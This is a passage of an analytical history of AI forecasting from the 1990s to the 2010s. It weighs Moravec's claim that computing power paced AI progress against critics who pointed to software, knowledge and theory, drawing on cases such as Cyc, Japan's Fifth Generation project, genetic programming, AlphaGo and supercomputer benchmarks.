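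On 24 March, Moravec conceded that if a few researchers were given 100 teraops overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". That is 100 million MIPS, his own estimate for the human brain, so he was accepting that something else would still hold them up even with hardware that matched the brain. But he maintained that in the conditions of the time, computing power determined the pace of progress.

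Hanson also asked whether faster hardware would speed up the acquisition of knowledge, since Moravec had said that human intuition rests on terabytes of it. Moravec didn't answer directly, but he agreed that bigger systems would need far more experiments and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted.

His disappointing results with the Connection Machine made him doubt that pooling money would work as well as the arithmetic suggests. A later model, the CM-5, would have suited his mapping program better, but the smallest version cost a few million dollars.

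Ordinary workstations were more useful for trials. Moravec had sometimes run learning programs on a few dozen of them for weeks over the holidays, when their owners were away. This works when each computer can test its own settings without waiting for the others. Using the workstations to control a robot day to day was impractical because the owners complained that their machines had slowed down.

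Cheap general-purpose computers also suit a search because their owners can reprogram them. In his 1998 paper, Moravec wrote that a universal computer may need ten or more times the resources of a machine specialised for one task. But the task usually changes in research, and the owner then has to replace a specialised machine.

### Four ways to spend $200 million

On 28 March Moravec sent Hanson a simple model. It assumed that a researcher and a workstation with full support each cost $100,000 a year, that the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. It also assumed that the cost of computing halves every year and that twice the money always buys twice the power. He then compared four sizes of research community.

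| Researchers | Power each, in baseline workstations | Moravec's year for human-level AI | Power each if they spend the full budget | Years needed at that power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 19.9 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 | 3 | 18.3 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 | 15 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 199 | 12.3 |

The workstation has to become a million times more powerful, which takes 19.9 doublings. A researcher who starts with a hundred times the baseline computing power already has 6.6 of those doublings and needs another 13.3, which Moravec rounds up to 14.

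The last two columns correct a mistake in Moravec's budgets. His plan with a thousand researchers costs $200 million a year, half for salaries and half for computers. His other three plans still spend $100 million on computers, but leave out the money saved on salaries. Ten researchers cost only $1 million in salaries, which would leave $199 million for computers, or $19.9 million per researcher.

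The correction brings the dates forward by a year at most, because doubling the money gains only one year of progress. For the same reason, Moravec saw little point in campaigning for large sums. When another commenter, David Villa, argued for a major investment in AI, Moravec replied that he was happy to work patiently towards AI "around 2020".

Even success in year 14 would have been of limited use at first, because each AI would cost $10 million a year to run and Moravec thought few applications would be worth that. Most people would have to wait several more years for the price to fall.

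The model also leaves out trials, which is a bigger gap than the missing salaries. In the model, human-level AI arrives in the year when one researcher's computer is powerful enough to run it, provided the researchers have made all the necessary discoveries by then. The thousand researchers have 20,000 years of combined work in which to make them, while the ten have 140. Each of the ten would therefore have to discover more than 140 times as much per year as each of the thousand.

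Their supercomputers would give the ten enough running compute sooner, but not more trials in total. In Moravec's version both groups spend $100 million a year on computers, so they buy the same amount of computing each year. Most of the computing comes in the last few years, when it is cheapest, so by their earlier date the ten would have done only about a hundredth as much as the thousand would have done by their later one.

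### Lottery tickets and the missing formula

Moravec himself rejected the ten-person plan. He thought ten people could not do enough trial and error in fourteen years, however good their machines were. He argued that information technology had advanced quickly because hundreds of thousands of people made frequent small contributions and occasional large ones. Many of these contributions depended on luck, he wrote, and more attempts made lucky results more likely.

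As a hypothetical example, if each researcher has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a crucial discovery in a given year, a group of a thousand has a 63% chance of making it that year. A group of ten has a 1% chance each year, and only a 13% chance over fourteen years.

This depends on what counts as a ticket. If each run of a program is a ticket, ten people whose computers are a hundred times more powerful hold as many tickets as a thousand people with ordinary ones. If each idea is a ticket, they hold a hundredth as many. Moravec's reply works only if ideas matter a lot, but in that case both the number of researchers and the amount of computing power limit progress. Falling prices avoid the choice between more researchers and more powerful machines, because everyone gets a faster machine and nobody loses a job.

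More tickets may also help less than the lottery comparison suggests, because researchers have to wait for one another's results before planning the next experiment. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, argues that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working on the same problem for ten. In a lottery, by contrast, a thousand tickets this week give a buyer the same chance as ten a week for a hundred weeks.

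Hanson called the model a start, but it still lacked the production function he wanted, of the kind that researchers later tried to estimate from data. The simplest common form is

rate of discovery = *k* × *L*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*),

where *L* is the number of researchers, *C* is their total computing power and *k* is a constant. The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, expresses how much people matter compared with machines.

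With *a* at 0.5, ten researchers who spend the full $200 million make discoveries at about 14% of the rate of the original thousand. With *a* at 0.1, they make discoveries 17% faster than the thousand. The best way to spend the money depends almost entirely on *a*, and neither man had a value for it. Moravec's remark about lottery tickets implies that *a* is not very small, and his claim that computing power determined the pace of progress implies that it is not very large.

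### Why not wait for cheaper computers?

Hanson added that if any number of people could work together without getting in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop AI research at once and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

Astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out the same idea for ordinary calculations the following year, in a half-joking paper that took them two days. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assume that speed at a given price doubles every eighteen months. A calculation that takes *N* months on a computer bought today will finish, if its owner first waits *s* months and then buys a new one, after

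*s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18) months.

Waiting leads to an earlier finish only if *N* is more than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. For example, a 41-month calculation finishes about three months earlier if its owner waits a year before starting it.

The astronomers assumed that people already knew which calculation they wanted, but researchers looking for a program have to learn from early failures which trials to make next. They also need years to become good at the work. Millions of beginners hired on the same day would mostly repeat one another's mistakes. The need for experience is a sound reason to start before the hardware is ready, but it weakens the case for a short lag between hardware and software, because the more a search depends on experience and earlier results, the less it speeds up when cheap machines bring in more people.

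### How many trials did evolution need?

Moravec did not know how many trials engineers would need, so he took an upper limit from biology. He wrote to Hanson that evolution had produced natural intelligence in no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, including all the failures, and that engineers had already made much of the same progress.

A million computers, each running one trial a second, would take about 32,000 years to complete 10^18 trials. Moravec assumed that engineers would need far fewer, partly because they could "cheat by occasionally peeking at the biological answers". The assumption is reasonable, but it makes the forecast depend on how many trials engineers can skip, and he gave no figure for that.

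His limit may also be much too low. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite an estimate of 10^19 insects alive today and a very rough one of 10^30 to 10^40 creatures in the history of life. Moravec may have meant only the animals most relevant to human intelligence, but he didn't explain the count.

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated what it would take to replay the evolution of nervous systems on a computer:

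1. The world's insects have at most about 10^24 neurons between them, and adding other animals brings the total to about 10^25.
2. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years, so a replay that lasts one year has to run a billion times faster than life.
3. Simulating one neuron takes anything from about one operation a second to more than a billion, depending on the detail.

They estimated the result at between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, although these inputs give a low end closer to 10^34. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16, and they calculated that another century of Moore's law would not close the gap.

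Engineers rerunning evolution on computers would not have to copy its waste. Natural selection did not specifically favor intelligence. Much of it involved other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they saw no good way to tell which. The rerun might have been possible on the computers of 2012 if the reduction were 25 orders of magnitude, but would remain infeasible if it were only 5.

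Our own existence is also weaker evidence that intelligence is easy to find than Moravec supposed. Even if intelligence evolved on only one living planet in 10^1000, anyone able to ask the question would live on a planet where it had. His older point about octopuses and birds is better, because clever behaviour evolved in them separately and we would be here to notice even if it hadn't. But it covers only the abilities those animals have. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many of the ways intelligence could be hard to evolve and should raise our confidence in human-level AI somewhat, though it remains consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve.

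### Small steps and the robot market

Moravec relied more on the path evolution took than on the number of trials. Each step from simple vertebrates to humans was small and useful to the animal that had it. He inferred that engineers could also proceed by small steps, without waiting for a major theoretical advance. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he called his plan an accelerated parallel to biological evolution. The plan would fit about 400 million years of evolution into four decades, making it ten million times faster.

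He said that information technology was already retracing the evolution of nervous systems at about that speed. But he matched computers to animals by processing power, so the comparison measures how fast hardware improved and doesn't show whether programs would improve as fast.

Natural selection also rewarded each small improvement in animals, and Moravec expected customers to do the same for robots. Someone using an ordinary computer can do the hard parts, such as collecting information from the physical world, but a robot has to do them itself. He therefore thought progress in AI would lead to sales more directly for robots than for computers. His 1999 proposal starts with a navigation unit for the factory vehicles and floor cleaners already in use, a market of a few tens of thousands of machines. Home vacuum cleaners would come next, followed by robots with arms, and each success would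 pay for the next improvement.

But a small improvement that helps an animal may be worth nothing to a customer. According to the Carnegie Mellon University proposal, the best self-guiding research robots ran for some hours before they got lost or stuck. Customers had refused earlier commercial robots until they could run for several months between failures. A company that made its robot ten times more reliable, from five hours between failures to fifty, might still have sold none.

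Moravec knew this from experience. He had been one of the first directors of Denning Mobile Robotics and had advised it for fourteen years. The company sold some useful machines for security work and floor cleaning but eventually failed. He told DARPA that small robot companies had no money for long projects and that large companies had other interests. He asked the government to pay for the improvement from hours to months because he had not found a company that would.

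## 1998 to 2001: Critics who said software would not keep up

Moravec had taken his evidence from fields where faster machines had visibly helped. Between 1998 and 2001, most critics of Moravec and the other hardware optimists didn't dispute that computers would keep getting cheaper. They said that the fields he chose were unusual, or that software had problems that cheaper computers would not solve.

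### Hanson's objection about the sample

Moravec's examples came largely from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because these fields seemed to need more computing power than was available. Hanson objected that results from these fields need not apply to the rest of AI. Performance in chess and speech would rise with better hardware whether faster machines helped with every AI task or only with those limited by computing power, so Moravec's examples can't show which is true.

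A fairer test would be whether progress in a knowledge-limited field sped up after 1990, when researchers' machines went from 1 MIPS to several hundred. Moravec had one example from reasoning, the Robbins proof, but that problem needed hardly any knowledge, since the program worked from a few short equations.

Moravec answered that researchers had misjudged what limited them. He thought that McCarthy, along with Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first reasoning programs, had made "a giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. Most human skill is unconscious, he wrote, and "requires Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". (A teraop is a trillion operations a second and a terabyte is a trillion bytes.)

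This is a large concession, because a computer with enough teraops for hardware parity can still start with none of the terabytes of data. Moravec had not directly told Hanson whether faster machines would help researchers collect that data.

Whether the concession damages the short-lag claim depends on where the knowledge comes from. A camera that delivers a megabyte a second produces a terabyte in less than twelve days, so raw data is easy to get. If a program can learn from such data, faster machines speed up the learning, and acquiring knowledge becomes partly a hardware problem, though somebody first has to invent the learning method. If people have to type the knowledge in, faster machines hardly help.

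### Cyc and the cost of typing in common sense

The leading attempt to supply knowledge by hand was Cyc, which Bostrom had given as an example of what to avoid. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His staff wrote down things that everybody knows but encyclopedias leave out, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. They used a formal logical language so that a program could combine these facts and draw conclusions.

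By 1995 the project had produced about a million rules in about a hundred person-years of work. That is 10,000 rules per person per year, or about 45 each working day. If a rule takes up 100 bytes, a million rules take up 100 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of a terabyte. At the same pace, writing one terabyte of rules would take a million person-years.

Counting bytes is crude, because one general rule can replace many pictures, but the calculation shows why typists could not supply Moravec's terabytes. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading, but reading never replaced the typists. By 2017 Cyc held more than 20 million rules and facts but had nothing like a person's common sense.

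Cyc supports Hanson's objection. Its staff got the same faster computers as everyone else in the 1990s, but the work still went only as fast as people could write rules. Moravec could reply that Cyc showed only that hand-coding was the wrong method. He wrote in *Ripples and Puddles* that even a successful Cyc would have broad verbal knowledge but no understanding of sights, sounds or touch.

### Duch and Japan's Fifth Generation project

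Duch, writing in the same exchange with Hanson and Moravec, was surprised that Moravec put so much weight on speed. He recalled that the Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second (LIPS) its machines would perform, and said that not much had come of it.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the project from 1982 to 1992 and spent more than 50 billion yen on it. The engineers built computers for logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules. One rule might be that if Ann is a parent of Ben and Ben is a parent of Cara, then Ann is a grandparent of Cara. Applying a rule once is one logical inference. The planners wanted a machine that could make at least 100 million inferences a second. They estimated that an ordinary computer needed 100 to 1,000 instructions for each inference, so their minimum target was equivalent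 to 10,000 to 100,000 MIPS.

The Japanese researchers reached the lower end of the target, with prototypes of up to 512 processors. Moravec had a 20-MIPS workstation in 1992, so by the planners' conversion they had at least 500 times as much power as he did for this kind of program. They used it for legal reasoning, chip layout and protein analysis. One of their theorem provers settled several open questions about quasigroups, which are algebraic structures closely related to sudoku-like grids. But the project did not produce the machines its planners had described in 1981, which were supposed to converse, translate and understand pictures.

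Duch's verdict is a little harsh on the mathematics but fair about everyday intelligence. The project met its speed target but missed its AI goals, which is evidence against the tracking claim. It is weaker evidence against the short-lag claim, because even 100,000 MIPS was only a thousandth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. As is usual with special hardware, few people outside the project could program the machines, and ordinary workstations soon caught up.

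Another commenter, Dan Clemmensen, raised the same difficulty while trying to help Moravec. He guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's chess chips. By his count Deep Blue had 256 of them, so anyone could add its power to a desktop computer for less than $6,000 and use it for other tasks. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI already existed and the rest was "'merely' a small matter of programming". Moravec answered that ordinary processors tend to overtake special chips. That may be true, but he didn't explain what anyone would have programmed the chips to do. Deep Blue's designers knew which operations they wanted to speed up, but nobody knew which operations to speed up for common sense.

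Moravec gave Duch a more general answer about scale. He wrote that a mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, and nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence. He estimated that computers fell short by a factor of a hundred million. This is a good argument that size is necessary, but it doesn't show that size is enough, since an elephant's brain is about three times as large as ours.

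### Perception before reasoning

*Ripples and Puddles* contains Moravec's fuller answer to people who thought the obstacle was conceptual. He compared conscious reasoning to ripples on a deep pool of abilities that animals evolved over hundreds of millions of years for seeing, moving and dealing with one another. Reasoning programs, in his comparison, reproduce the ripples in a shallow pan. They do well at tasks that people find awkward, such as long calculations, but lack the underlying abilities. He likened perception programs to muddy puddles, which he expected to deepen as engineers added computing power.

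This partly answers the objection about the sample. If reasoning depends on perception, AI has to start with the processor-limited fields, and researchers in the knowledge-limited fields were stuck because they had tried to build reasoning first. Moravec expected engineers to add reasoning programs last, on top of robots that could already see, learn and imagine what would happen next.

He also described how computing power and insight can substitute for each other, depending on how much of the brain's work each piece of program is meant to reproduce.

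- A program that simulates every neuron needs the least cleverness and the most computing. It does need good models of neurons and a wiring diagram of a brain.
- A program that replaces a few hundred neurons at a time with efficient code needs about 100 million MIPS, which is Moravec's estimate. Somebody has to work out what each group of neurons does.
- A program that captures intelligence in a very abstract way might run on the computers of 2000. Finding it might take "lifetimes of work by world-class geniuses".

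McCarthy's belief that old computers were fast enough belongs with the third option. Moravec didn't rule this out, but he still thought, as he had in 1976, that clumsier programs are easier to find. This is a better argument than his old claim that brute-force solutions were already known, but it has the same gap. For most of the brain, nobody had the wiring diagram or knew what the groups of neurons did.

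Moravec doubted that neuroscientists would supply the missing software in time. He cited a rule from Valentino Braitenberg, who studied small nervous systems, that it is usually easier to design a circuit that behaves in a certain way than to work out how an existing circuit produces that behavior. He therefore expected progress to come from robots that customers would pay to improve, whereas the inventor Ray Kurzweil's timetable relied on copying the brain.

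### Lanier's "reverse Moore's Law"

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, attacked both men's forecasts. Lanier (2000) wrote in *One Half a Manifesto* that the great shame of computer science was that people did not seem to write software much better as computers got much faster. He thought he saw a "reverse Moore's Law", in which software becomes slower and more bloated until it uses up whatever the new hardware provides.

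His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Around 1990 it took an hour. In 2000, on a far faster machine, he had to leave it running overnight. He gave several reasons why this sort of thing happens:

- Many tasks grow faster than their data. If a program compares every file with every other, a hundred times as many files means 10,000 times as many comparisons, and a computer a hundred times faster takes a hundred times as long.
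- The parts of a computer improve at different rates. Disks had grown faster than the connections that read them.
- Software is brittle, meaning that a small mistake can stop it altogether. Big programs accumulate old code that was never meant to work together, and programmers spend more and more time on the mismatches.
- Programmers in a hurry to use the newest chips don't plan ahead, which makes the next version harder to write.

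The indexing example is weaker than it looks, because Lanier's computer had more to index and had not become slower. If, to use invented numbers, the disk grew a hundredfold and the speed of reading it grew tenfold, indexing the whole disk would take ten hours instead of one, but the computer would get through ten times as many files an hour. Also, the job in Moravec's estimate, the seeing and thinking that one person does, doesn't grow as computers do.

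Brittleness is the more serious problem for the hardware optimists. If a humanlike program has to be very large and written by hand, a faster processor does little to stop its parts from interfering with one another. Lanier asked whether brittleness was only human error or was in the nature of software, and called that the most important question about the future of mankind if Moravec and Kurzweil were at all credible. He leaned towards the second answer, arguing that in both software and biology, the parts that can change quickly can't change very much. Germs, for example, soon become resistant to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, made a related complaint about software in 2011.

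Three years earlier, Bell and Gray (1997) had written in *The Revolution Yet to Happen* that algorithms had sped up at the same rate as hardware, measured by the operations needed for a given job, such as drawing an artificial scene. This is compatible with most of what Lanier saw. A word processor can get slower and more bloated while researchers find much better ways to draw a scene, because the researchers have one well-defined task and can measure how well a method does it.

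### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, answered with prices from speech recognition, a field in which he had worked for years.

| | 1985 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $50 |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 100,000 words |
| Continuous speech | No | Yes |
| Time to train it on the user's voice | 3 hours | 5 minutes |

Speech recognition had improved, as Lanier conceded. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of better software, because customers in 2001 ran the program on much faster computers. The price also fell partly because the program sold more copies. Speech is also one of the processor-limited fields, so Hanson's objection applies to it.

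Kurzweil also estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. He said that better tools and ready-made code let three or four people at his companies do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. Doubling every six years gives an eighteenfold gain over 25 years, which roughly fits his example.

Kurzweil's estimate of growth in programmer productivity does little to support his case, because he also put the doubling time for hardware at about one year. At these rates, computers would deliver a million times more computing per dollar after twenty years, while programmers would be only ten times more productive. If a humanlike program needed a thousand times more work than a big team could do in 2001, productivity would take sixty years to rise enough. Although Kurzweil was right that software was improving exponentially, his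 own numbers support Lanier's claim that it was falling further behind hardware.

Kurzweil's forecast depended on not writing most of the program by hand. He proposed to copy the brain's methods instead, and rejected both a huge "CYC-like expert system" and a large evolutionary search left to produce intelligence on its own. His best example was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. When Watts's models processed the sound first, a speech program could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier programs could not do.

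Kurzweil expected similar models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. He thought the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes once the repetitions are removed, less than Microsoft Word. The genome sets up processes that start out partly random and organise themselves as the child experiences the world, so it doesn't have to describe each connection. Kurzweil added that programs that organise themselves this way can become more complex without the brittleness of hand-written logic.

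That last point is a strong answer to Lanier, since a learned program has fewer hand-written pieces that can conflict. The argument from the genome is less convincing. It is evidence that the brain's design is short, but engineers could not work out that design from the genome, and they had models of perhaps a twentieth of the brain's regions. Duch had already warned that researchers could either simulate a few neurons well or simulate many so crudely that the simulated neurons no longer did the same job.

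Kurzweil said that adequate hardware was necessary but not enough. He expected $1,000 of computing to match the brain by 2020 and the software to follow around 2030.

### Holland and Koza at Stanford

Several of these people had argued in public before Lanier's essay appeared. On 1 April 2000, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, an audience member's account, puts the crowd at 700 to 800. The speakers included Moravec, Kurzweil, John Holland and John Koza.

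Kurzweil told the audience that something like Moore's law also applied to software, but when Holland asked him why, Kurzweil mentioned only better programming tools. Holland objected that software had not followed Moore's law, and gave the board game Go as his example. He said that people had only a very slight understanding of intelligence and would not get far without much better theory. He compared AI with fusion power, on which governments had spent billions over five decades with little progress because, he thought, the theory was not good enough.

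Holland's opinion carries some weight because he had done more than almost anyone to develop trial and error as a method. He had invented the genetic algorithm, a way of making a computer breed solutions to a problem, and he still wanted theory. Koza had extended the method to whole computer programs. Koza (2004), in *Introduction to Genetic Programming*, gives a small example, in which the computer has to find the formula x² + x + 1 from its values alone:

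1. The computer makes up four formulas at random: x + 1, x² + 1, 2 and x.
2. It scores each one by its total error for values of x between −1 and 1. The errors are 0.67, 1.00, 1.70 and 2.67.
3. It picks parents, favouring those with small errors, and swaps pieces between them. Here it takes x² + 1, written as x × x + 1, and replaces the first x with the whole of x + 1.
4. The result is (x + 1) × x + 1, which equals x² + x + 1, so the search is over.

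Harder problems need far more tries. At the symposium, Koza said that getting a program to learn some tiny aspect of human intelligence or perception had taken about 10^15 operations. He compared this number with one second of brain activity and thought it showed how far away machine intelligence was. A 100-MIPS computer needs almost four months to perform 10^15 operations.

Kurzweil pointed out that once a program has learned something, people can copy it as often as they like. Koza's figure measures experiment compute, the computing needed to find the program, and doesn't include the computing the finished program uses. On a mailing list a few days later, Billy Brown estimated that a machine that could do 10^15 operations a second was already under construction for about $100 million, and that AI researchers would have similar machines within a decade or so. Bradbury (2000) replied to Brown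 in *RE* that training is what makes a brain expensive, so intelligence would become very cheap once people could copy the training.

These replies deal with the effort needed to make one small piece. Brown thought that people might evolve small components but that "putting it all together is a big problem". If each added piece multiplies the number of combinations to test, the whole can take much more effort than making all the pieces separately.

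Koza's own results are some of the best evidence that more computing power improves a search for programs. His group started with toy problems and moved through a series of increasingly powerful machines.

| Years | Computer | Increase in power | What the group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1997 | 64 small processors | 9 times | Two results as good as people's |
| 1995–2000 | 64 faster processors | 22 times | Circuits that engineers had patented in the 20th century |
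| 1999–2001 | 70 Alpha processors | 7.3 times | Circuits complete with physical layout |
| 2000–2002 | 1,000 Pentium II processors | 9.4 times | Six equivalents of 21st-century patents |
| 2002 | The same, in four-week runs | 9.3 times | Two patentable new inventions |

The increases multiply to about 126,000. Not all of this came from Moore's law, since the last step came from longer runs and much of the one before it came from buying a thousand processors instead of seventy. By 2010 researchers had used genetic programming to produce at least 76 results that matched or beat human work by one of eight tests, such as improving on a patent. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, found that these results were broadly correlated with growth in computing power and predicted that more would follow.

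Lanier had also worked with evolutionary methods and enjoyed them, but he wrote that more than a decade of such research had produced impressive isolated results without improving software in general. Koza's list is consistent with this, because it consists of things like filters, antennas and sorting procedures, where a computer can score each candidate without help. Koza recommended the method for problems that nobody knows how to program but that have a clear objective, and nobody could write a scoring rule for common sense.

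### How a program won at Go

Go was a good example for the critics because the method that beat Kasparov at chess did not work for Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess. At Deep Blue's rate of 36 billion positions in three minutes, a program could look only four plies ahead without alpha-beta and at most eight with it. A bigger problem was that nobody could write a good evaluation function, because players can tell very little about who is winning by counting pieces. In the late 1990s, strong players could beat the best programs even after giving them 25 or more free moves.

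The first big improvement was Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays many quick, largely random games from the current position to the end, counts the wins, and spends more of its games on the moves that are doing well. The method needs no evaluation function. The physicist Bernd Brügmann had tried a simpler random method in 1993, but his program played weakly. Rémi Coulom and others found the successful version in 2006, when computers were far faster. By 2013 such programs could beat professionals who gave them a four-stone head start, but not in even games.

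DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, then added neural networks. Its program AlphaGo worked like this:

1. One network studied about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs and learned to predict the next move. It was right 57% of the time.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its connections to win more often.
3. A second network learned from 30 million positions, each from a different self-played game, to estimate who would win. This was the evaluation function that nobody had been able to write.
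4. During a match, the program ran a Monte Carlo search. The first network suggested which moves to explore and the second judged the positions they led to.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. It ran on 48 of Google's own chips for neural networks. The Economist's *The future of computing* presented the match as a sign that software would drive progress as Moore's law slowed.

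The ideas were certainly new, and Holland was right that Deep Blue's approach would not have won on a faster computer. But the ideas also needed a great deal of hardware. DeepMind trained an earlier version of the networks on 50 graphics chips for about four weeks. If each chip managed a trillion useful operations a second, which is a rough guess, the training took about 10^20 operations. Moravec's 100-MIPS personal computer of 1997 would have needed roughly 40,000 years to do the same. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 2000 would have needed most of a year, not counting failed attempts, and no Go programmer could have borrowed it for that long.

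The history of Go therefore fits Moravec's view of how people find programs better than Holland's. DeepMind's researchers combined existing methods, let the program learn from examples and from its own games, and tested each version by playing it against others. They did not start from a theory of how people understand Go. Like the tests of Koza's circuits, theirs needed no human judge. Faster machines made both the testing and the learning practical, and because the program could learn, people no longer had to write down what a good position looks like.

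DeepMind soon needed much less hardware to play Go. In October 2017 it described AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's chips and won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. As in chess, people first solved the problem with a lot of computing power and then wrote a program that needed less.

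## 2001 to 2011: Supercomputers pass the estimates without human-level programs

In 1997 Bostrom expected the fastest supercomputers to reach Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^14 operations a second, between 2004 and 2008. They reached it in 2005, when no program was close to general human ability.

### When the largest computers reached the estimates

Blue Gene/L, which IBM built for a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, was the first machine to pass 10^14 operations a second. In March 2005, when it was half finished, it ran at 135.3 trillion operations a second, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA/LLNL supercomputer breaks computing record*. The complete machine had reached 280.6 trillion by October, though Bostrom, writing that month, gave 260 trillion. TOP500's *November 2005* (2005), an edition of the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers,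 notes that no other computer had passed 100 trillion.

| Date | Fastest supercomputer | Operations a second | Brain estimate passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Earth Simulator | 3.6 × 10^13 | 10^13 (Moravec, 1988) |
| March 2005 | Blue Gene/L, half built | 1.35 × 10^14 | 10^14 (Moravec, 1998, and the low end of Bostrom's range) |
| November 2011 | K computer | 1.05 × 10^16 | 10^16 (Sandberg, 1998) |
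| June 2018 | Summit | 1.22 × 10^17 | 10^17 (the high end of Bostrom's range) |

These speeds come from LINPACK, a test in which the computer solves a very large set of equations. Most other programs run more slowly on supercomputers. But at Blue Gene/L's dedication, a physics program from the laboratory's ordinary work sustained 101.5 trillion operations a second for more than seven hours, according to InformationWeek's *IBM Supercomputer Hits New Top Speed As Competition Looms*. The machine therefore slightly exceeded Moravec's figure on useful work too.

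Bostrom also correctly forecast that supercomputers would reach his upper figure between 2015 and 2024. The speed of the fastest machine doubled about every fifteen months from December 1997, when he put it at 1.5 trillion operations a second, to 2018, when the fastest was Summit.

Simulating the brain in much more detail would need far more computing power. In May 2005 a Swiss institute and IBM started the Blue Brain project, which aimed to simulate 10,000 neurons of the cortex on a computer running at 22.8 trillion operations a second. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second. His 1997 assumption of 100 billion neurons would make the estimate ten times higher. He treated such figures as a ceiling, since an artificial brain probably doesn't need every detail of a real one.

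### What the optimists wrote about their own forecasts

Bostrom later added postscripts to his paper. In August 2000 he thought hardware was advancing somewhat faster than expected, and that progress in software was harder to measure. In October 2005 he wrote that Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's estimate and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In March 2008 he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. He explained that the paper had set out "the case for" expecting it by then, without denying that there was a case against.

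That is a fair reading of Bostrom's abstract, but it leaves out that the neuroscience was not ready. His original paper had suggested that people might know enough about the cortex by 2004 to 2008 to imitate groups of a thousand neurons efficiently. They did not, although the computers were ready. His argument for a short lag had always depended on the hardware and the neuroscience arriving together.

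Moravec's own review, from April 2004, is mostly about hardware. He noted that several supercomputers could do more than 10 trillion operations a second, "though not available for robotics work". Virginia Tech had built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Moravec's new company, Seegrid, was building self-navigating vehicles whose onboard computers did about a billion operations a second, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy.

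Moravec's forecast for reptile-like robots slipped by almost twenty years between 1991 and 2003, which the review does not mention. In 1991 he thought that a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade should make them possible. In *Rise of the Robots*, written in 1999, he predicted them for 2010 and expected them to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. In *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003), he moved the date to 2020 and raised the computing requirement from 5,000 to 10,000 MIPS.

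Vinge (2005) was more willing to imagine failure. He gave a conference of systems programmers four scenarios, including one called "Legacy Software Forever", in which programmers can't manage complexity above a certain limit. Software becomes more bloated and achieves less, and enormous projects fail. Research in physics and materials depends on software, so it suffers too, and hardware stops improving, which is the reverse of Moravec's 1976 feedback loop.

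The scenario came with a rule, "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible performance of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware performance. Going from 1 MIPS to 1,000 would then help as much as going from 1,000 to a million, and exponential growth in hardware would give only linear gains in software. This is less of a problem for the hardware optimists than it sounds, because chess ratings behaved roughly like this and a chess machine still beat the world champion. The outcome depends on how big each gain is compared with the distance left to go, which the rule doesn't specify.

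Vinge still thought greater-than-human intelligence was the most likely future apart from disasters. Vinge (2010) told an AI conference that hardware still seemed to be progressing as Moravec had projected, and he kept his original window of 2005 to 2030.

### Why 2005 did not settle the question

Moravec's claim was about $1,000 machines in the 2020s. He had already said in 1998 that nobody would use the first supercomputers with human-equivalent computing power for AI, so his 2004 point that roboticists couldn't get access to the supercomputers was not an after-the-fact excuse.

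Blue Gene/L fits his description well. A single $290 million contract covered it and a companion machine, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *DOE announces ASCI contract* (2002), and both were mainly for simulating nuclear weapons. Physics Today's *World's Fastest Supercomputers Open to Academia* (2005) reports that unclassified research got roughly 12% of the time. For Blue Gene/L, that share averages about 3.4 × 10^13 operations a second, or a third of Moravec's estimate for one brain, shared by unclassified projects in all the sciences.

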